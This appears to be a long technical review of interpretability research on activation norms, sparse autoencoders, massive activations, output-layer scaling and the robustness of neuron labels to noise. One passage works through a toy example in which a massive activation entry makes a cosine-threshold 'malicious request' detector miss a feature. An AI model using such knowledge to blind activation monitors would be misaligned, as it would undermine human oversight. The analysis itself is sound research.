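Naihin and Stambler tested how much the norm matters in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with RMSNorm. At each of three layers, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts. They replaced either the direction or the norm of one token's activation with the other token's, leaving the other property unchanged, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities by KL divergence. Swapping directions changed the output 219 times as much as swapping norms. The ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 across the three layers and grew with depth, as expected if the norm acts through the updates that later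 layers make.

The figure of 219 comes from comparing changes of very different sizes, though. Suppose two tokens' activations are perpendicular and have norms of 100 and 110. Swapping norms moves the first vector by 10, while swapping directions moves it by about 141. Most random pairs are probably like this, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found little variation in norm within a layer in seven models, including Qwen.

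Naihin and Stambler also tested larger changes of norm. They multiplied one token's norm by factors between 0.5 and 5, and compared the damage with that from replacing its direction with a random one. The random direction did 2.2 times as much damage at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. So at layer 9, changing only the norm had nearly half the effect of randomizing the direction.

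Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes in magnitude and direction that move a vector the same distance. To move a vector of norm 20 by a distance of 5, for example, they either scaled it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotated it by about 14 degrees in a random direction. They did this to all tokens at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small model that uses LayerNorm, and measured how much its loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose from a baseline of 4.107.

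| Displacement | Loss increase from scaling | Loss increase from rotation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Direction still matters more than magnitude, but the ratio between their effects shrinks towards 1 as the changes grow. On subject-verb agreement, magnitude matters more. The intact model preferred the grammatical sentence in 89.5% of pairs. At a displacement of 5, rotating the activations lowered this to 87.9%, while scaling them lowered it to 69.1%.

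Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes a token's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. They report a correlation of only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. Scaling tokens at random almost inevitably weakens that correlation, so its drop to 0.036 does little to explain why agreement gets worse.

Their repair experiment fits the midway-scaling argument better. They scaled the stream but fed layers 8 to 15 the normalised inputs from an undisturbed run. This recovered 29.9% of the lost performance. Given these inputs, the layers must have written their usual updates, so most of the remaining damage presumably came from adding normal updates to a stream of the wrong size.

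The most direct evidence on RMSNorm is a single check on TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses it. Scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small displacements, the opposite of the Pythia result. OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, matched Pythia on loss. One small model isn't enough to establish that RMSNorm caused the reversal, but the result is some evidence against the claim that RMSNorm models ignore magnitude.

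These results don't establish whether a readout should use the norm. Vardhan and Teja also trained probes to identify a token's part of speech in Pythia-410M. The full vector gave 82.3% accuracy, the direction alone 81.6% and the norm alone 29.7%, with chance at 16.7%. A part-of-speech probe could therefore discard the norm and lose only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, even though changing the norm inside the network damages its grammar.

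### How a model lowers its confidence by adding norm

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that depends on the norm of the residual stream. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write to directions that have almost no direct effect on the model's word scores. Their output increases the norm, so the final normalisation divides the stream by a larger number and the word scores move closer together. This makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top prediction.

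Suppose the final residual stream is (3, 4, 0), and its first two entries after normalisation are the scores of two words. Normalisation divides each entry by the stream's root-mean-square size, 2.89, so the scores are 1.04 and 1.39. If an entropy neuron adds 5 to the third entry, the size rises to 4.08 and the scores fall to 0.73 and 0.98. The second word still leads, but by 0.24 instead of 0.35.

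To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average values, both with the final normalisation's divisor free to change and with it frozen. Freezing the divisor removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to LLaMA2 7B.

Entropy neurons show that a model can use its norm, but they aren't evidence for using raw projections as a readout. In the example, the projection onto the second word's direction stays at 4 when the neuron acts, while the cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.57, in proportion to the score the model computes. The cosine is the better readout here because the neuron adds length in another direction rather than scaling the whole vector.

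In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed per-token normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced the per-token divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned after each replacement. On a filtered text collection, the finished models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. The entropy neurons stopped having any effect, and the models became overconfident.

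The fine-tuning also made the norms of different tokens more similar, partly because Baroni and colleagues added a training term that rewarded this. GPT-2 can therefore predict text almost as well when its tokens have similar norms. The original models may still have used the differences in norm, since removing every normalisation at once, without gradual retraining, broke those models.

### Normalised inputs and cosine scores

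Developers of SAEs were already normalising inputs in 2024, mostly to make training easier. With an L1 penalty, for instance, doubling an activation vector and all its latents' values doubles the penalty but quadruples the squared reconstruction error. The penalty therefore counts for less relative to the error when vectors are long, so long vectors tend to activate more latents.

These procedures differ in whether they remove differences in norm between tokens. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to a norm of 1. The formula in *Llama Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the average norm over tokens, which preserves these differences, although the paper describes its inputs as normalised to a fixed norm. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies SAEs to robot-control models, normalises each vector separately but first subtracts a learned offset, so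 the result can still depend on the original norm.

Naihin and Stambler leave the degree of norm dependence to training. Their encoder gives a latent with direction w the score

e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + offset,

where x is the activation vector after centring, and a and b are learned. With a = 1 this is a projection, up to a constant factor and the offset, and with a = 0 it is a cosine. Doubling the norm multiplies the first term by 2^a.

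Under projection, the earlier token with norm 10 and cosine 0.3 narrowly outscored the one with norm 4 and cosine 0.7. With a = 0.26 and b = 0, the first token scores 0.55 and the second, which is better aligned, scores 1.00.

These SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. They have 65,536 latents, of which an average of 80 are active per token. An exponent shared by all latents settled near 0.26. When each latent had its own exponent, the mean was near 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Doubling the norm raises the first term of the score by about 20% with the shared exponent and about 6% with the mean per-latent exponent.

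Naihin and Stambler take the low exponents as independent confirmation that direction is the useful signal. But training started from a = 0, and at layer 27 the per-latent mean was still rising, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.113 after 50 million and 0.362 after 500 million. A run that started at a = 1 would be a more convincing test. The exponents also reflect what helps the SAE reconstruct its input, which may differ from what the network uses.

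The need to reconstruct also explains why training collapses if a is fixed at 0. In an early run at layer 27, a pure cosine encoder explained less than 1% of the variance in the activations, and 97% of its latents never activated. Cosines can't exceed 1, while activation vectors at that layer have norms of around 400, so the decoder couldn't produce vectors of the right length. Adding a learned constant scale reduced the share of dead latents only to 76%.

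Naihin and Stambler avoided the collapse with a variant they call magnitude-bypass, in which the latents depend only on the cosine and the SAE rescales its finished reconstruction to the input's norm. This variant trains successfully, so a = 0 fails because of the decoder, not because latents need the norm to detect features.

### What cosine scoring changes

The main comparison uses single-latent probing. For each of eight labeled datasets, the researcher picks the latent that best predicts the label and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent.

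| | Standard | Shared a | Per-latent a | Magnitude-bypass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Single-latent probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Variance explained, highest-norm quarter of tokens | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Accuracy on sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 | 0.795 |

At equal reconstruction quality, the per-latent version gains 14.6 points in probing accuracy. The gains are largest for identifying natural languages and programming languages, but the gain is still 9.1 points without those two datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, the gain was 3.4 points. The first three columns of the accuracy row are averages over three training runs.

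The standard baseline's accuracy varies more than the table shows. In three experiments with nominally the same settings and 50 million training tokens, it was 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731, a spread wider than the headline gain. The cosine version was more accurate each time, by 7 to 12 points, so we can be more confident that it improves accuracy than about the size of the improvement.

To find out where the gain comes from, Naihin and Stambler matched latents from the standard and per-latent SAEs that activated on the same tokens and had similar decoder directions. Only 8,661 matched. The standard SAE's unmatched latents activated 22 times as often on the highest-norm quarter of tokens as on the lowest-norm quarter, compared with 4.7 times for the per-latent SAE's. When the probes could use only matched latents, the gain shrank to 2 points. Naihin and Stambler conclude that norm detectors filled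 most of the standard SAE's dictionary, leaving it without latents for many concepts.

The tokens behind these activations had an average norm 48 times that of a typical token. A few massive activations may therefore account for much of the pattern.

Another of their experiments suggests instead that the standard SAE had learned the relevant directions but that projection was a poor way to read them. When they scored a trained standard SAE's latents by cosine, without changing its weights, probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost equal to the 0.766 of an SAE trained with cosine scoring. Scoring the cosine-trained SAE by projection lowered its accuracy to 0.698. Changing the score could not have recovered directions that the standard dictionary lacked, so the dictionary must have contained them, at least in these shorter runs of 50 million tokens.

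Without offsets, a token's norm can't affect which latents TopK selects, yet cosine scoring raised probing accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802 with TopK. This makes sense because a classifier compares one latent's values across many tokens, so differences in norm can make a threshold on that latent less accurate.

Rescoring an existing standard SAE lowered its explained variance from 0.709 to 0.599 and its average number of active latents from 80 to 55. The rescored SAE therefore can't replace the original, but someone who only wants to detect a feature may not need the reconstruction.

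### Failures on long vectors

The value of −184 in the table means that the standard SAE's squared error on the highest-norm quarter of tokens was 185 times the variance within that group. Its reconstructions of those tokens' activations were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. Another team's SAE failed in the same way, with a value of −136, so the problem isn't peculiar to one training run.

This is hard to reconcile with an overall value of 0.770. Naihin and Stambler attribute the difference to the variance within the top quarter being small compared with the variance over all tokens. For that to explain it, the overall variance would have to be about 200 times larger. That is implausible when the top quarter contains the widest range of norms, so the two figures may come from different sets of tokens. The failure on long vectors looks real, but −184 is not a reliable measure of its size.

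Cosine scoring doesn't make reconstruction robust to changes in norm. When Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs on activations scaled by random factors between 0.5 and 2, the cosine-scored SAEs lost 4.5–5.8% of their explained variance, compared with 1.8–3.4% for the standard ones. Cosine scoring makes the encoder depend less on the norm, but the decoder still has to reproduce it.

### Where magnitude helps

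The standard SAE beats the per-latent version only on the sentiment dataset, by 3.5 points. Accuracy on that dataset is 0.924 with a shared exponent of 0.26, 0.880 with per-latent exponents averaging 0.08, and 0.795 with no norm dependence. The standard SAE may do better here because the norm carries some information about sentiment, and a weak dependence on the norm seems enough to capture it, although these figures come from single training runs.

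Whether the cosine or the projection better predicts a latent direction's effect on the output also depends on depth and architecture. Naihin and Stambler removed each direction from the residual stream and compared how well the two measures predicted the resulting change in the model's output across tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of latents at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. The layer 9 result is expected from the midway-scaling argument, because the norm can still affect many later updates. Much of the cosine's advantage at later layers comes from comparing short vectors with long ones. Among tokens of similar norm, it was the better predictor for only 40–70% of latents.

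The trend is the opposite in three models with LayerNorm. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine's share fell from 100% at layer 8 to 40% at layer 24. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's mean subtraction lets information about the norm through, though they call this an open question. LayerNorm's formula doesn't support this explanation, because LayerNorm takes the mean within each vector and so removes a common factor just as RMSNorm does.

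Individual latents also didn't become easier to understand. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most, then used that description to predict the latent's activations on new text. It succeeded for 20.1% of standard latents, 19.2% with per-latent exponents and 21.3% with the shared one. If most standard latents merely detected norm, they might have done worse on this test. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that these latents may encode information their eight datasets don't cover.

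They nevertheless recommend cosine scoring as the default for SAEs on normalised models. Their paper, a spotlight at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, covers no chat-tuned models and none above 8 billion parameters. Its evidence is enough to make the cosine a sensible first choice for detecting topics or languages in the later layers of an RMSNorm model, but not to justify discarding the norm. A readout can report the direction and the norm separately, as magnitude-bypass does internally. A researcher can then check how much accuracy a given feature loses without the norm, as Vardhan and Teja did for parts of speech.

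## What happens when one direction in activation space is much larger than the rest?

In many trained transformers, one direction in activation space is far larger than the others because a few tokens have very large values in a few fixed coordinates. An SAE trained on these activations can have a near-perfect reconstruction score while missing much of what the smaller directions contain. The latents that seem most important can also differ between training runs.

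### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) defines an entry of an activation vector as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. On a short text, at most four of roughly 40,000 entries at a layer are massive. These massive entries occur in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them.

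LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activation entries, but they work like a fixed offset and carry almost no information about the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these entries to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the entries to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%.

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which receive much of other tokens' attention regardless of their own meaning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive values to one or two early layers, mainly their MLPs. The values stay in the residual stream until a late layer adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In the layers between, RMSNorm turns each of these tokens into nearly the same vector, which the attention modules can use as a sink. Sinks don't require massive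 activations, though, since changing the normalisation can suppress the massive values and leave the sinks in place.

Researchers still disagree about what triggers massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes them to a single coordinate of that layer's input passing a threshold. It also reports that an assumption behind an earlier explanation roughly holds in only one of six models.

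A massive entry in an activation vector can lower a feature's cosine without changing its projection, as the output of an entropy neuron can. If A = (3, 4) gains a third entry of 1,000 and the "malicious request" direction becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), the projection stays at 4.8 but the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.005. A detector with a cosine threshold set on ordinary tokens would miss the feature on this token.

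### The first principal component

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most around its mean. A single token can determine it. Suppose one token in 100 has the value 1,000 in some coordinate and the others have 0. The mean is 10 and the variance is 0.01 × 990² + 0.99 × 10² = 9,900. If the variances in all other directions add up to 100, this coordinate accounts for 99% of the total variance.

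Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) of middle-layer activations accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in ten language models. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along PC1 correlates at more than 0.999 with the norm, or length, of its activation vector.

Training creates this imbalance. The first principal component (PC1) holds about 92% of the variance in the middle of trained Pythia-160M, but only 4% to 5% when the same architecture has random weights. The model's final normalisation removes most of this imbalance, reducing PC1's share from 64% to 6%.

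### Why the most important latents change between runs

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on each model with several random seeds, usually five, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and kept at most 64 active per token. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passed the result to the language model and recorded how much its prediction loss rose. They counted a latent as shared if another run had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

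The table gives the average percentage of latents that recur in another run. The last column is for SAEs trained on activations with PC1 removed.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All latents | 50 most important | 50 most important, PC1 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
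| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents have no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. We would expect important latents to match more often, because the model and its data should constrain them more tightly. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, show the expected pattern.

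SAEs from different training runs can share few latents because many sets of latents can reconstruct the same large component. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0, 0) and an SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 10 does so exactly. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 8.33, because their second entries cancel. Another run could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). The cosine between any latent in the first pair and any latent in the second is 0.36, too low for them to count as shared.

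The same cancellation makes these latents look important. Removing one latent of the first pair leaves (5, −6.67, 0), which has only half of the large component and a large error in the second entry. To find out which change raises the loss more, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, this produced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss caused by removing the whole latent, so most of the rise comes from breaking the cancellation.

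Each SAE has only 38 to 106 of these partially aligned latents, about 1% of those in use, and at most 2.6% of them recur. The problem therefore affects the top of the ranking much more than the rest. Among GPT-2's 300 most important latents, 60% recur. But researchers often study the top few latents when they trace how a model performs a task.

The size of the effect depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's active values with other active values of the same latent, instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred. In Pythia-1.4B, the figure was still only 27.5%. Part of GPT-2's instability therefore comes from replacing values with zero, but this doesn't explain all of the results.

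### The dominance factor

Variance explained, the usual score for an SAE's reconstructions, weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

w × (unexplained share of PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest).

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the unexplained share of the rest is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan call 1/(1 − w) the dominance factor, and their measurements match it to within 0.2%.

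In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for a share w = 0.99888 of the variance, so error outside PC1 is divided by about 890 when it is counted in the total. The SAE leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but this is only 0.33 × 0.00112 = 0.00037 of the total variance, so the SAE scores 99.96%. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would score 99.89%. In GPT-2 the factor is 32, and an SAE that scores 99.6% has an error of 14% outside PC1. In Gemma-2-9B the factor is only 3.3.

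Multiplying all activations by the same constant doesn't change w, so it can't reveal the problem. Normalising each token separately can reveal it, because this reduces the influence of long vectors on the variance. Delisle and Tan evaluated the GPT-2 SAEs that OpenAI released with Gao and colleagues' preprocessing. For one of them, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalised ones.

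Normalisation makes the score more informative but doesn't necessarily improve the SAE. When Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs with similar preprocessing, the unexplained share outside PC1 stayed at about 14% in GPT-2 and rose from 32% to 47% in Qwen.

Excluding a few tokens can also change the score greatly. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, excluding the longest 0.8% of activation vectors reduces PC1's share of the variance from 99.1% to 2.5%, which implies that the total variance falls by a factor of about 100. Naihin and Stambler report conflicting scores for the same layer of Qwen3-8B, 0.770 overall and −184 on long vectors. These would be easier to reconcile if the overall score excluded such tokens.

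Vision models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance, and SAEs leave 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the variance outside PC1. Some versions of the model have register tokens, which are extra tokens that take over the role otherwise played by image patches with very large activations. In these versions, PC1 holds about 4% of the variance and the two errors are almost equal.

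### Removing the large component

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which they call bypass, is to subtract each activation's PC1 component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. The language model still needs this component, since replacing it with its average in Qwen raises the loss from 2.58 to 8.44. The SAE doesn't need to learn it because one number per token describes it completely.

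Bypass makes the top latents more reproducible and also reduces the error outside PC1, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other eight models where this was measured. Part of the gain comes from latents that no longer represent PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen use about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. Bypass uses one extra number per token, but in Qwen, limiting the SAE to 63 active latents to compensate preserves 99.4% of the gain.

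Reproducible latents aren't always easier to describe. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each of the 100 most important latents, and another use the description to predict where the latent would activate. They scored the predictions by AUC, then repeated the test with the models' roles swapped.

| Model | Standard → bypass, first pairing | Standard → bypass, roles exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
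| GPT-2 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.665 → 0.715 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.669 → 0.743 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.586 → 0.699 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 → 0.768 | 0.728 → 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.789 → 0.751 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.831 → 0.733 |

Scores also rose for the other two Pythia models tested, but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, the latents that reconstruct PC1 activate almost exclusively on the beginning-of-text token. Such latents are easy to describe and predict, which probably explains the high score before bypass. If so, a good description of a latent is not evidence that it will recur in another run.

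Bypass also did little to improve feature detection. With 20 latents per classifier, average accuracy on four sentiment, topic and emotion datasets changed by less than one percentage point in every model. With a single latent, the change ranged from −2.6 to +1.8 points. This is some evidence against Naihin and Stambler's suggestion that norm detectors crowd out other latents. If they did, removing a component that tracks the norm should have improved single-latent accuracy more consistently. However, the two teams used different models and datasets, and Delisle and Tan averaged activations over tokens.

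Another solution is to add a penalty on the sum of the activation values. In the toy example, the single aligned latent has an activation of 10, while the pair's activations add up to 16.7, so the penalty is smaller for the single latent. On GPT-2, a penalty with weight 0.3 raised the share of top latents that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

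The number of partially aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, which is not quite what the example suggests. These latents became reproducible, with 72% recurring in another run, so different runs seem to divide up PC1 in similar ways. The right weight also depends on the training set-up. In a second GPT-2 experiment, the same weight left an average of 0.05 active latents per token, and the SAE reconstructed practically nothing outside PC1.

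Researchers can use an existing SAE without retraining it if they exclude from the importance ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of the latents in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur in the nine models of the first table. The filtered ranking is also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan edited five top latents to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original ranking, but it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively, with the filtered one.

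Excluding the first position of each text is simpler still, but works only if the massive activations are at that position. It reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Even in Llama, it depends on the beginning-of-text token that the tokeniser normally adds. Without that token, PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance after the exclusion.

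None of these methods makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With bypass, 44% to 68% of all latents recur in another run, about the same as before. A named latent may therefore have no counterpart in a retrained SAE, even when PC1 is no longer a problem.

**Whitening** goes further than bypass by dividing every principal component by its standard deviation, so that the activations vary about equally in all directions. A small constant limits how much this magnifies directions with almost no variance. In Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% for bypass with the same number of coefficients, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. Errors in PC1 counted for less in the SAE's training loss, and undoing the whitening magnified them.

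### Unequal scaling at the output layer

The output layer can also amplify some directions far more than others. It multiplies the final hidden activations by a matrix to produce scores, called logits, for the possible outputs. A singular value decomposition breaks this multiplication into two steps: scaling the activations along each of a set of perpendicular directions by its own factor, or gain, and then rotating the result. If two directions have gains of 100 and 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared logit error as an equal error along the second.

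Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, tested how this weighting affects SAEs. ("Readout" is their name for the output layer.) They trained one SAE on the logits with the average logit subtracted, and another on the same data with the gains divided out. Each version can be converted exactly into the other, so both contain the same information and any difference between the SAEs comes from how the data are scaled.

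The first experiment used artificial data made from known sparse features, so the learned directions could be compared with the true ones. The score is the average cosine similarity between matched directions. When the features were sparse in the hidden space, before the output layer applied its gains, the SAE trained on logits did worse as the gains became more unequal. It scored 0.913 with equal gains, 0.744 when the largest gain was 10 times the smallest, and 0.506 when it was 100 times the smallest. Dividing out the gains restored the score to 0.913 at every ratio.

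The result reversed when Xiao and Wilson generated the features in the logit space. With a gain ratio of 100, the SAE trained on logits scored 0.836, while the one trained without the gains scored 0.482. Whether to remove the gains therefore depends on both their ratio and the space in which the features are sparse, and for a real model nobody knows that space in advance.

Correcting the training loss alone isn't enough either. In another experiment with features generated in the hidden space, the SAE trained on logits scored 0.484. Weighting its errors as if the gains had been removed raised the score to 0.628, and also rescaling the encoder's inputs raised it to 0.818.

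Xiao and Wilson then trained SAEs on three small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and SmolLM2-360M, whose gain ratios range from 14 to 79. They used three text datasets and two levels of sparsity, for a total of 18 settings. Removing the gains improved the reconstruction of the hidden activations in all 18 settings but worsened the reconstruction of the logits in 17. Both results follow from the weighting, because an SAE trained on logits gives more weight to the directions that affect the logits most.

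This method offers little to researchers who already train SAEs on hidden activations. In these three models, removing the gains yields the same hidden activations in rotated coordinates, and the method improved variance explained by at most 0.0124 over ordinary hidden-state SAEs. Longer training can also shrink the advantage over logits. In a smaller test with six possible outputs, that advantage fell from 0.0198 after 60 passes through the data to 0.0016 after 1,000. The gains in that test were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.4, so the result is weak evidence about more uneven output layers.

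Whitening had mixed results here too. In 34 of 36 comparisons on the artificial data, it identified the active features better than removing the gains did. On SmolLM2 with one of the datasets, it explained only 22% of the variance in the hidden activations, compared with 64% when the gains were removed. Whitening equalises the variance of the data, whereas Xiao and Wilson's method removes only the output layer's weighting.

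Better reconstruction didn't produce better detectors. Xiao and Wilson looked for single latents that identify a text's emotion, topic or sentiment, and compared them with single raw coordinates of the hidden activations along the output layer's directions. The best raw coordinates had a higher average AUC than the latents in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18. Removing the gains doesn't change the raw coordinates' AUC, because it only scales each coordinate by the same factor for every text.

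## How does noise in the test images change the label given to a neuron?

Unlike scaling, noise in an image can change an activation vector's direction. Srivastava and colleagues tested how noise affects neuron labels in what they describe as the first robustness analysis of neuron labelling. They found that noise too faint to see can change many labels, even though each label draws on thousands of images, over which random noise might be expected to average out. The number of labels that change depends heavily on the labelling method and on what counts as a change.

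### From activations to a label

In the image classifiers that Srivastava and colleagues studied, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer. It applies the same filter at every position in an image, so its output is a grid of activations. They describe labelling in three steps:

1. Record the neuron's grid for every image in the probing dataset, and set the quantile threshold, which for Network Dissection marks the top 0.5% of activations.
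2. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image by interpolation, and mark every pixel above the threshold. This gives a binary map of where the neuron responds.
3. Compare the maps with the candidate concepts, and choose the concept that matches best.

Network Dissection and MILAN share the first two steps but differ in the third. In the noise experiments, Network Dissection used Broden, a collection of 63,296 images with pixel-by-pixel outlines of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each concept, it computes the same overlap score as in the "pet" example, but counts pixels instead of images, over the whole dataset. Suppose a neuron's maps cover 1,000 pixels, buses cover 2,000, and 390 pixels are in both. The overlap score is 390 / (1,000 + 2,000 − 390) = 0.149.

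To score a possible description c, MILAN takes the set E of images that activate the neuron most, with the active regions marked, and computes

log p(c | E) − log p(c).

A captioning network estimates p(c | E), the probability of description c given the images E. A second network estimates p(c), the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron. Subtracting log p(c) from log p(c | E) penalises generic descriptions. For example, if "objects" has probability 0.10 for these images and 0.05 in general, it scores log 2 = 0.69. If "buses" has probabilities 0.04 and 0.001, it scores log 40 = 3.69 and is chosen, even though it is less probable for these images.

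Noise can affect MILAN both by changing which images and regions activate the neuron and by corrupting the images given to the captioning network. Network Dissection compares the neuron's maps with outlines that don't depend on the noise, so noise can change only the maps.

### How many labels change?

Srivastava and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the probing images and labeled the neurons again. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, and 0.05 is about 13. Even at 0.05, the noisy images looked the same to them as the originals. The network was VGG16, a scene classifier with five blocks of convolutional layers. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed among the 512 neurons in the last layer of the fifth block.

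| Share of images with noise | Network Dissection, 0.02 | Network Dissection, 0.05 | MILAN, 0.02 | MILAN, 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| 40% | 2.9% | 6.8% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| 60% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 15.4% | 18.6% | 27.3% |
| 100% | 6.1% | 17.6% | 28.7% | 41.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, noise of 0.02 can change the concepts assigned to up to 28% of neurons, a figure that comes from MILAN. With Network Dissection, the same noise changed 31 of 512 labels, or 6%. MILAN was run on 36,500 scene photographs and Network Dissection on Broden, so the gap isn't due to method alone.

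For Network Dissection, the number of changed labels grows roughly in proportion to the share of noisy images and is highest when every image is noisy. The noise therefore probably changes where neurons respond as well as how strongly. Weakening every response equally would change no labels. If the noise mainly weakened responses, a mix of clean and noisy images would change the most labels, because the clean images would dominate the top 0.5% of responses, as the beds did when only the bus responses were halved.

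MILAN's figures are harder to explain. They are already high when 20% of the images are noisy and climb slowly from there, but they jump when the noisy share goes from 80% to 100%, which the scoring formula does not predict.

The effect of noise also depends on a neuron's depth in the network. The next table shows the results when every image has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of Network Dissection labels that changed with each type of noise. The last gives the average similarity between MILAN's descriptions from clean and noisy images, where identical texts score 1.

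| Block of VGG16 | Gaussian | Uniform | Bernoulli | MILAN similarity, Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.848 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.813 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 5.9% | 12.5% | 0.735 |
| 5 | 17.8% | 21.7% | 41.6% | 0.742 |

(The Gaussian figure for block 5 differs from the earlier 17.6% by one neuron, presumably because the tables come from separate runs.)

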